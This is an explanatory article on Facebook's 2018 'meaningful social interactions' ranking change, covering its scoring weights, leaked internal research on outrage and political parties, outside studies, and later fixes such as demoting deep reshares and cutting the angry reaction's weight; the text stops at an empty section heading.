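# Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" ranking change and what its integrity researchers found

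## What Facebook changed in January 2018, and why

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change the ranking of News Feed, the scrolling list of posts that users see on opening the site or app (renamed Feed in 2022). It would move posts likely to get people talking to one another above those that people only read or watched, so users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Facebook called what it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Inside the company, MSI was also the name of a metric, a weighted count of the comments, reshares, reactions and likes that passed between users.

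Outsiders learned how Facebook calculated that number only in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. In some of them, the company's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage and reported that European political parties blamed it for pushing them towards negative messages. Much of the dispute since then has been about what the company counted and how heavily.

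### How a ranked feed works

Most people who open Facebook have more posts waiting than they will ever read. Ranking is the automated ordering of those posts, based on predictions of how each user will respond. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Adam Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, listed four elements of ranking: an inventory of available posts, signals (data points about the posts and the user), predictions, and a relevancy score for each post. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still describes a four-step process that starts with gathering the inventory.

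Facebook (2021) gave a fuller account on its engineering blog. When a user opens the app, the system collects whatever friends, groups and followed Pages (the public profiles of businesses, media and politicians) have shared since the last visit. It adds some older posts that the user never reached, and it can bring back a post the user has already seen if friends have since started a conversation under it. The average user had more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. A lightweight model cuts the candidates to about 500, and larger neural networks estimate how likely the user is to like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. The software then combines those estimates into a single score for each post:

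$$V = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

Each Y is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is that response's weight. The system sorts posts by V, then makes a final pass to add variety, for instance by breaking up a run of videos.

Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, but people choose the weights. A company might prefer to rank posts by a broader aim, such as whether they leave the user better off. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that nobody can measure a single post's effect on a person's long-term satisfaction, while the platform can see immediately whether that person reacted. Platforms therefore use engagement, meaning measurable actions such as likes, comments and reshares, as a proxy for broader aims.

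Facebook had been ranking posts in this general way for years before 2018. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN report, Metz quoted a Facebook spokeswoman who denied that MSI was a "sea change", since ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. Her point is fair but incomplete, because Facebook kept its ranking system while changing the goal and, with it, the weights.

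### Well-being and the 2017 decline

Facebook publicly justified the change as good for users' well-being. In his post of 11 January, quoted in Nieman Lab's *If Facebook stops putting news in front of readers* (2018), Mark Zuckerberg cited research linking contact with people we care about to long-term happiness and health. Passively reading articles or watching videos, he wrote, "may not be as good". He was therefore changing product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but he thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

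*Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the companion announcement, explained how the ranking would work in practice. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, such as a request for advice or a news article that was prompting a lot of discussion, and show those higher. Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Live video would do well because it drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video. Mosseri also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company knew from the start that people could game comments.

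Facebook had reason to want good news that month. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) that the announcement followed a year of criticism over misleading news and Russian activity around the 2016 American election, and that more hearings in Congress were coming. It also reported that the change would not affect advertising.

Even so, at least one outside researcher took the well-being argument seriously. Working from public statements before the leak, Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, read the change as a rare case of a large platform adopting a proxy for well-being, both as a target for its staff and as an objective for its software. He traced the idea to a December 2017 post by two Facebook researchers, who had reviewed studies suggesting that messaging and commenting among friends helps people,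 while reading without interacting may make them feel worse. But evidence that people benefit from talking to friends doesn't show that they would benefit from a feed tuned to produce comments. The day after the announcement, Joshua Benton argued at Nieman Lab that judging news by its likes and comments would favour stories that provoke an emotional response, and that hyperpartisan Pages had already built their audiences that way.

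The other motive, which appeared in internal memos and training videos, was to reverse a fall in comments and other engagement and to get people posting again. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 article by Hagey and Horwitz and the third in the Wall Street Journal's series on the leaked documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts had been declining for years despite the company's attempts to stop it. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

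Facebook never established why the numbers had dropped. A data scientist acknowledged this in a 2020 memo, although the teams that studied the problem suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people's posts. Another employee suspected ranking itself, in a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published with other internal files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee granted that usage drops as soon as Facebook turns ranking off, but argued that because a ranked feed hides the posts of dull acquaintances, users have no reason not to befriend them. They end up with an audience of near-strangers and are reluctant to post anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, better ranking was unlikely to reverse the decline in original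 posts.

Facebook's business motive was public before the leak. On 31 January 2018 Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting with people in News Feed was more profitable than time spent passively consuming video, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). Outside measurements already showed Americans spending fewer minutes on the site, and the analyst Brian Wieser told Nieman Lab that the announced changes could be a response to what Facebook was observing. The fall in commenting and posting got much less publicity. Staff did not necessarily see the business motive as conflicting with concern for users' well-being. In a training video that Hagey and Horwitz described, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added a commercial reason: "People will probably leave the app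 if it's bad for them."

### A month to set the weights

The News Feed team settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working metric by the end of the year. According to an internal note dated 21 December, that left "a little over one month" to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. Metz used the note to reconstruct how the team made that decision.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

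The team also drew on experiments in which Facebook arranged for some posts to get a few more likes and others a few more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of response. Getting people to post more was the company's problem in 2017, but people may well post more without feeling any better.

Staff set the rest of the weights by judgement, and some of the weights predated the metric. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation by Merrill and Oremus (2021), reports that Facebook had counted an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as worth five likes since 2017. The company reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so signals a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook tended to give high weights to new features it wanted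 people to adopt.

The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz gives 15 points for the RSVP and Hagey and Horwitz give 30, but they agree on the other values. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. The test ignored tone, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word condolence. Merrill and Oremus found that, until a revision in 2020, even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

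Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, which reflected the survey's main finding. Interactions between members of the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, saw this adjustment as an attempt to counter the logic of engagement, since software that had learned what each user responds to would need no separate instruction to favour friends.

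The high value of a reshare with text is harder to reconcile with the survey, because many respondents cared little about being reshared. Narayanan guesses that Facebook wanted to identify posts that could go viral and spread them further.

*Performing Platform Governance* (Huang and Krafft, 2024) quotes Facebook's internal definition of MSI, from Haugen's disclosure, as covering interactions between two different users. Under that definition, a reader's like on a newspaper's post did not count. A newspaper's or party's post added to the count when people reshared it and their friends responded, or when readers replied to one another in the comments.

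An invented example shows how the points add up. Suppose a family photo draws 40 likes and 4 long comments from close friends, and assume a multiplier of 1 for close friends. The likes bring 40 points and the comments 120, so the photo scores 160. Now suppose a political party attacks a rival in a post and sets off an argument among strangers, who leave 40 likes, 20 angry reactions, 15 long comments and 10 bare reshares on one another's contributions. That comes to 40 + 100 + 450 + 50, or 640 points, and the multiplier for strangers reduces it to 192. The attack still beats the photo. The discount removes 70 per cent of its points, but the comments alone had supplied 450 of them. (Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction, eventually to zero.)

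Facebook used the total of these points to measure whether the feed was producing more of what it wanted. The ranking system could not use this total directly, because it has to place a post before the user responds to it. According to Narayanan's reconstruction, which is his best understanding of the documents, the software predicted the probability of each type of interaction, multiplied it by the weight for that type, added up the results and adjusted for closeness. With these weights, a one-in-thirty chance of a significant comment raised a post's score as much as a like that was certain.

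The documents also show that Facebook measured meaningful interactions from day to day by counting users' behaviour, with surveys helping to set the weights. Stray had mistakenly gathered from a call with investors that the company measured them by asking a panel of users what they had found meaningful.

Some outside researchers thought Facebook had not prepared enough. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that such a change called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also said that people in countries such as Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into the metric and that the company had run three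 tests at different strengths on a subset of users before launch.

### What happened to usage

By the measures the company cared about, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz reported that tests in August 2018 indicated it had slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. The company had wanted to reverse the fall in comments. Metz described a more positive research note from November 2019, according to which the metric had been "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018, with gains in interactions between users, daily users and revenue.

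The two accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz wrote that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Metz, citing the November 2019 note, wrote that users spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both may be right, since people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed, and a drop in video watching there could outweigh a rise in time on the feed. Neither article gives the figures needed to confirm this.

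In a better-known figure, Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that recent changes had cut time on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. The drop occurred in the last quarter of 2017, before the new ranking began, so it does not measure that ranking's effect. Zuckerberg attributed it to changes in video recommendations and other adjustments, and WBGO (2018) also dated the video changes to autumn 2017. Stray took the drop as a sign that the new objective was strong enough to alter what people saw.

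The gains were also uneven. By April 2018 Facebook had found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, according to the note that Metz described, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions much, and that ranking public content better would increase them more.

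Publishers lost readers, as Mosseri had warned they might. Traffic fell 12 per cent at ABC News, 13 per cent at BuzzFeed and 46 per cent at Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to figures from the measurement firm Comscore cited by Hagey and Horwitz. Because these figures compare total traffic before and after the change, they don't show how much of the decline was due to Facebook. More than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change was the final straw after years of shifting policies.

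## What the company's researchers found about outrage and political parties, 2018 to 2019

The new ranking slowed the fall in comments, but many users disliked the result. Facebook's data scientists surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, soon after the change, and Hagey and Horwitz reported that many respondents felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. Their article gives no percentages. The surveys also don't establish why users were unhappy, because lower "quality" could mean anything from too many quarrels to too few of the videos that the ranking had pushed down.

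That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher built on shareable posts, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. His example was a list headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with one another about race. Peretti also saw junk science and gross images doing well, while news videos and articles about self-care or animals struggled to spread. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

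BuzzFeed had money at stake, since it was among the publishers that had lost traffic that year. Peretti relied on his company's own numbers and what he could see of other publishers' posts, and one viral list doesn't establish a trend. But his email is a little more credible than an ordinary complaint about lost reach, because he was complaining about a post that had succeeded. His example also fits the scoring, which counted arguments between readers as interaction regardless of tone.

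### Negative comments, clicks and reshares

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher looked for the pattern in the company's data and wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks", which Metz described. Among posts linking to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed. Haugen's lawyers later used a similar internal finding in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, they quoted a report that "the more negative comments a piece of content instigates", the more traffic its link was likely to get.

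This is better evidence than Peretti's email, but it is a correlation with several possible explanations. The ranking may have shown quarrelsome posts to more people, some of whom clicked, or infuriating stories may attract both comments and clicks wherever they appear. A post that many people see will also get more clicks and more comments, including negative ones, and neither press account mentions whether the researcher allowed for that. Comparing similar posts under the old and new rankings would have helped to separate these explanations.

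The memo focused more on incentives. Clicks bring publishers advertising money, so a publisher who noticed the pattern could profit from it, whatever its cause. The author expected some publishers to "do the right thing" and others to maximise profits at the expense of their audience's well-being. Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food", the author wrote, but the short-term value was not worth the long-term harm.

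*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) compared news organisations' posts in six countries and found that negative ones were both less common and less engaging than the rest. The study classified the tone of the posts themselves, while the Facebook researcher counted negative comments underneath them, so the two results need not conflict. A jokey list about white people could easily be classified as non-negative and still start a fight in the comments. Publishers may therefore benefit much more from provocation than from gloomy news.

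Facebook's data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo. They wrote that the company's approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on public posts about news and politics, and one of them later called this "an increasing liability". They thought reshares caused much of the trouble. A reshare can bring a stranger's post into someone's feed with a friend's name attached, and the new ranking weighted reshared material heavily. The researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and concluded that the weighting made angry voices louder. Hagey and Horwitz gave no figures for that prevalence, and a high concentration of such content among reshares does not show how much more of it people saw after January 2018 than before.

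According to one memo by the researchers, content that came through close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. The part of the formula that favoured close relationships therefore seems to have done roughly what Zuckerberg promised. Hagey and Horwitz wrote that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit, but they gave no common measure for comparing the two.

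### What the parties told Facebook

The best-known internal finding is about political parties. Two Facebook researchers described it in a report dated 1 April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, the index of leaked files that Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues compiled for Gizmodo, lists the report as "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

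The evidence came from interviews. Press accounts do not name everyone the team met, but a Washington Post article from Warsaw, which Stars and Stripes carried in October 2021, identifies some of them. The report attributed complaints about polarisation to Poland's two largest parties, the governing Law and Justice and the opposition Civic Platform, which called the situation "unsustainable". Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. The team also met Pawel Rybicki, who had worked on President Andrzej Duda's 2015 campaign, and Dominik Batorski, a founder of the social media analytics firm Sotrender. Rybicki said he had mostly raised content moderation, and Batorski recalled that Facebook had focused on the transparency of political advertising; neither described the meeting as mainly about ranking.

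Major mainstream parties in several countries told the researchers that Facebook had created a structural incentive for attack politics, which they linked to the "outsize influence of radical parties" on the platform. They claimed that the 2018 change had altered the nature of politics for the worse. According to Metz, the parties argued that Facebook's emphasis on reshares systematically rewarded "provocative, low-quality content". They said engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they felt they had to post far more negative material than before.

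The most precise claim came from Poland, where one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The report did not name the party. Civic Platform's team would not tell the Post whether its staff had told Facebook anything like this, and Law and Justice officials declined to be interviewed.

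Spanish parties ran sophisticated operations to spread posts widely and quickly. They had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". They also told the researchers they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". One Facebook employee wrote that the Spanish findings made their "heart cringe" and described watching their mother become polarised.

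Some parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policies, as well as their tone, towards what did well on the platform. The researchers said that negative messaging had the knock-on effect of leading parties into more extreme positions. They had heard similar complaints about the ranking change from parties in Taiwan and India, though the published accounts give no details. Many parties, including some whose messaging had turned strongly negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

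Interviews like these are good evidence of what party staff believed but weaker evidence about the ranking itself, which staff could observe only through the reactions, comments and shares on their posts. Mainstream parties also had reasons to blame Facebook for their own attacks and for the success of radical rivals. But parties also complained outside their meetings with Facebook. Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media and democracy at the Wilson Center in Washington, told Hagey and Horwitz that many parties in Central and Eastern Europe had complained that the change made it harder to reach supporters through their Pages. She thought they now had an incentive to win back exposure with posts that attracted comments and shares, often by tapping into anger.

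Jankowicz's explanation helps explain how Facebook could have given a larger share of public Pages' reach to those that started arguments, even though it reduced that reach overall.

The parties' account contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence: negative posts spread more widely after the change, parties noticed and adapted, and politics itself became harsher or more extreme as a result.

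### Whether negative posts travelled further

For the Post, Batorski analysed public data on posts by Poland's major parties. After 2018, negative messages were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the parties' complaint, but share counts depend on how many people saw a post as well as how many of them shared it. A Facebook spokeswoman, Dani Lever, objected to a separate ranking of Polish posts, arguing that engagement does not predict reach. Her point is fair, although outsiders had to use engagement because the company did not publish reach.

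Negative posts already had an advantage before 2018. Rossini, Southern and colleagues (2023), in *Unleash Britain's Potential (To Go Negative)*, cite studies of Austria's 2013 election and Hungary's 2014 election. In both countries, negative Facebook posts attracted more comments and shares but had little or no advantage in likes. In 2018, Facebook gave comments and some reshares many times the weight of a like. This suggests the change strengthened the existing advantage of negative posts, though the studies can't show by how much.

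Negative posts had the same advantage after the change. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) coded 8,153 posts by parties in twelve countries during the 2019 European Parliament campaign and found that negative posts attracted more shares. In Norway, *Going negative across platforms and time* (2026) followed nine parties from 2013 to 2024 and found that negative posts at first drew more engagement on Facebook, but that the gap shrank over time. The Norwegian study measured engagement by likes, so it doesn't show what happened to the comments and reshares that the new formula favoured.

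The political scientists Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah collected posts by county-level Republican and Democratic parties from January 2016 to August 2021 on Facebook and, for comparison, Twitter. Local parties on the two sides had attracted similar levels of interaction on Facebook for years, but a statistical model showed a break in autumn 2018, when Republican pages began to receive substantially more likes, comments and shares. No such jump occurred on Twitter, and Democratic parties were posting more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The share counts come from Kissell's (2022) interview with the researchers, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*.

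| Shares of local parties' Facebook posts | January to June 2018 | January to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |

Republican shares rose about elevenfold in a year, while Democratic shares rose less than fourfold. The Twitter comparison suggests that Republican supporters had not simply become more active everywhere online, although the two platforms have different users.

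Both columns of the table fall after Facebook announced the change in January 2018, so if the new ranking caused the gap, it did so after a delay or through a later adjustment. In June 2018, senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about the ranking changes. Reuning thought the autumn break lined up with what the leaked documents revealed, but he also wrote that without access to the algorithm "we cannot say what caused the change". Meta called the link "implausible", pointing out that MSI had reduced public content and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. Some public content could still have gained despite the overall cut, but the November 2018 midterm elections are a serious rival explanation. The counts also don't measure tone, so they can't show that Republican posts spread because they were angrier.

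### How far parties changed their tone

The Polish figure of 80 per cent is one unnamed team's estimate of its own output, which nobody can check without knowing the party. Batorski's analysis gives reasons for caution about applying it more widely. Civic Platform appeared to turn more negative in 2015, when it lost power, more than two years before Facebook's change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018, despite any pressure from the ranking towards attacks.

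Batorski covered only official pages, though, and much of the political attacking happened elsewhere. Law and Justice campaigned against what it called LGBT "ideology", but not through its main account. A party could have kept its own page positive while others attacked its opponents.

Some Polish party staff gave accounts closer to the one in Facebook's report. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem and had not met the Facebook team, told the Post that "Facebook wants blood". She said that posts quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people. Her team had tried short videos and sharing posts in groups instead, with limited effect. A consultant to Civic Platform's social media team also noticed more extreme content spreading in 2018. The far-right Confederation had fewer complaints. Its social media head, Tomasz Grabarczyk, called the ranking a "hate algorithm"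 and added, "I think we are good with emotional messages."

Data from twelve European countries, including Poland and Spain, show a much smaller shift than the Polish estimate. Attacks on opponents made up about 5 per cent of party posts in the 2014 European campaign and about 7 per cent in 2019. Baranowski and colleagues also found fewer negative posts than positive and neutral ones in 2019. The Polish team may have used a much looser definition of "negative", and an average over many parties can hide a large change in one of them. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that European parties in general switched to attack politics.

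Rossini and colleagues examined 3,560 Facebook posts from the 2017 and 2019 British general elections and found that parties attacked more in the second campaign. Attack posts also drew stronger engagement. Facebook changed its ranking between the two elections, but those two years also brought conflict over Brexit, which the researchers had given as a reason to expect a harsher campaign. In Norway, negative campaigning increased across Facebook, Instagram and Twitter taken together, which suggests that Facebook's formula was not the only cause. There were marked changes after the right-wing populist Progress Party changed leaders.

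Parties clearly believed that attack posts did well, and some described acting on that belief. It is uncertain how many changed what they posted because of MSI, and by how much. Parties that had seen attack posts do well before 2018 may have used the announcement as a convenient explanation for what they were already doing.

### Effects on politics itself

There is even less evidence that the change altered politics beyond Facebook. Some later work suggests that it altered the mix of posts on Facebook itself. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 American users which public Pages and groups they followed, then collected posts from a sample of those Pages and groups. The researchers used the trend before 2018 to project what would have happened without the change. Political posts' share of the total was 15.5 per cent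 higher than projected in the first year after the change and 22.1 per cent higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a projected share of 18 per cent would have become about 21 per cent in the first year. The share rose because the number of other posts fell, while the number of political posts barely changed.

Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts that drew little engagement. However, their data consist of what Pages and groups published, before any ranking took place. A simpler explanation is that non-political Pages posted less once fewer people saw their posts. That would make Facebook's public content more political without any party changing its behaviour. The study did not estimate whether the political posts became angrier after the change. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) argues that the 2018 weights may have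 increased ideological segregation in the news people engaged with, but says that a firm conclusion would require better data.

The ranking's effect on public debate is difficult to isolate. In Spain, for example, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43 per cent in 15 months. But the firm started counting after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the new ranking began, and the constitutional crisis alone could have increased hostility.

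In Poland, the Confederation formed in late 2018 and won 7 per cent of the vote a year later, a result that Grabarczyk said was "70% thanks to Facebook". He was a campaigner assessing his own medium, so he may have overstated its effect. The party also had a younger and more motivated base than most of its rivals, and because it formed after the ranking change, nobody can compare its performance under the old and new rankings.

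The claim that parties adopted more extreme policies would be the most serious if true, but it has the least evidence. Hagey and Horwitz don't name any party that changed its policies or say which policies changed. Researchers could look for such shifts in party manifestos, which are public, but they would still have to separate Facebook's influence from that of the 2015 migrant crisis and the far-right parties that had grown since.

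## The proposed fixes and Zuckerberg's response, 2019 to 2020

In April 2019, the same month Facebook's researchers wrote up their interviews with European parties, a data scientist at the company proposed slowing the spread of some reshared posts. In his memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quoted, he cited similar complaints from political operatives and publishers, who had told Facebook that they "rely more on negativity and sensationalism for distribution" because the new ranking favoured reshares. He added that harmful posts could go viral before the company could catch them.

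Over the next eighteen months, Facebook's integrity staff, whose job was to reduce misinformation, hate and manipulation, worked on several ways to limit the reach that posts gained by being provocative. Facebook adopted some of their proposals everywhere and others only for certain topics or countries.

### Deep reshares

The data scientist wanted to limit deep reshares, which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Suppose Ana posts a rumour, her friend Ben reshares it, and Ben's friend Cara reshares Ben's copy. Cara's friends now see a rumour that has been reshared twice, and most of them don't know Ana.

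He proposed demoting deep reshares, which means placing them lower in the feed without removing them. Facebook's version of the fix counted reshares instead of checking who knew whom, and demoted posts at a depth of two or more. The two definitions mostly overlap, but if Ben reshares Ana's post, a friend of his who doesn't know Ana sees what the data scientist would call a deep reshare, even though its depth is only one.

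A study quoted by Social Media Today found that views after two reshares made up 38 per cent of all views of misinformation in link posts and 65 per cent of views of misinformation in photos, against about 20 per cent for content from Pages. Reshare depth therefore looked like a useful signal, since demoting deeply reshared posts would reduce views of misinformation proportionally more than views of Page content. But even a complete block at that depth would have left 62 per cent of views of misleading links. Pages are also an imperfect comparison, because ordinary people's harmless photos may travel through long reshare chains too.

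Facebook later used the demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. An employee wrote that it had been effective there at reducing inflammatory content, in a comment under *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post announcing a later test. The employee was replying to a colleague who had noticed that the linked evidence on depth came only from the United States. The employee also pointed to analysis for India and Indonesia but gave no figures for any of the four countries.

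Demotions had a more general weakness. Merrill and Oremus reported that the average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. If Facebook halved the score of a billion-point post that its software had classified as harmful, the post would still appear at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. ("Civic" was Facebook's label for content about politics, elections and social issues.) Staff could avoid this problem by changing what went into the score.

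### The angry reaction

One employee warned early on that valuing emoji reactions at five likes could favour "controversial" posts and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 the company cut the value of every emoji reaction to four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and health misinformation, and that political figures were exploiting the angry reaction.

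In April 2019 Facebook began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents where the company had used the demotion or what effect it had. By July staff were circulating a proposal to count several reactions the same as a like, or not at all. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes each because they seemed safer. Its author thought this would be much easier than identifying toxic comments, provided senior managers were comfortable valuing emotions differently.

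Facebook dropped the worldwide version of the change at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out," an employee wrote afterwards. Some staff had made a reasonable case for caution, arguing that anger is a "core human emotion" and that posts which make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Staff raised the idea again later in 2019, and one suggested removing the angry button altogether, but Facebook left the weights unchanged.

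Further research in 2020 found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This made it hard to defend the angry reaction as a sign of a meaningful interaction. Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 times that of a like, then gave the reactions different weights for the first time.

| Weight in likes | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
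|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018, after the first cut | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, after the second cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| By about October 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Merrill and Oremus dated the last step to September 2020, but Metz found an employee post from 15 September that planned it for about 1 October. Metz also quoted a July document in which staff asked "Comms", evidently the communications department, whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". So the choice of number was based partly on the company's public image as well as on the research.

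After the change to the angry reaction, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their overall activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off after all, but they gave no figures for the improvement. Facebook also planned other changes for the same time, including no longer counting deleted or single-character comments, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the change to the angry reaction alone.

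Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how the Post presented this history. A reader who saw "five points for anger, one for a 'like'" in the headline could easily conclude that Facebook had valued anger above happier reactions, when "love" had been worth the same. Usage figures support the objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week, about 26 times as often as "angry" (429 million), so the extra weight for reactions must also have boosted many posts about happy events such as weddings and births.

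But equal weights could still give harmful posts an advantage. If misinformation drew angry reactions and a dull, accurate article drew likes, the misinformation gained five points per reaction and the article gained one per like. Techdirt's rewrite also wrongly describes the 2018 cut as applying only to the angry reaction, which makes Facebook look quicker to respond than it was. Merrill and Oremus reported that the cut applied to all the reactions equally.

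The usage figures also suggest why Facebook lost so little by making the final cut. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions supplied less than 1 per cent of the combined points from likes, "love" and "angry", before any adjustment for closeness and without counting comments. For the same reason, the cut can't have changed the ranking of most posts by much. In the invented example used earlier, the family photo scored 160 points and the party attack 192 under the 2018 weights. Setting the angry reaction to zero, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the attack's score to 162, which is still higher than the photo's because most of the attack's points came from comments.

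### Downstream MSI

Besides the viewer's own response to a post, Facebook's software predicted how other people would respond if the post passed down a chain of reshares. Staff called the value of those later interactions "downstream MSI". In simplified form, the calculation was:

$$\text{score} = \text{points expected from the viewer} + P(\text{reshare}) \times \text{points expected after the reshare}$$

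An invented example shows why this mattered. Maria opens Facebook, and the software must choose between showing her cousin's news about a new job and an alarming rumour about a local hospital. She may well congratulate her cousin. She probably won't care about the rumour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that she will reshare it, and the software predicts that a reshare would draw ten long comments from other people, worth 300 points in total.

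| | Cousin's new job | Hospital rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Maria likes it (1 point) | 20% × 1 = 0.20 | 2% × 1 = 0.02 |
| Maria writes a long comment (30 points) | 5% × 30 = 1.50 | 0.5% × 30 = 0.15 |
| Maria reshares it without text (5 points) | 0 | 1% × 5 = 0.05 |
| **Expected from Maria** | **1.70** | **0.22** |
| Expected after her reshare | 0 | 1% × 300 = 3.00 |
| **Total** | **1.70** | **3.22** |

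Based only on Maria's own likely responses, the cousin's news scores almost eight times as high as the rumour. Adding downstream MSI puts the rumour first. Maria has only a 1 per cent chance of resharing it, but the software shows it to her because she might pass it on to people who will argue about it.

Integrity staff wanted to remove this component. Hagey and Horwitz reported, without giving figures, that reducing it in early tests on civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Cameron and colleagues list the launch note as "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", which suggests that staff replaced the component with another signal.

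The partial launch depended on software that could recognise civic and health posts. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 that the software often failed to do so. She estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of even this sensitive content still had the old ranking, according to Rev's transcript of the hearing, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021), but she didn't explain how she reached that number. As an example of gaps in language coverage, she said that Ethiopia had six languages and Facebook's integrity systems supported two of them.

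### Levers that ignored what a post said

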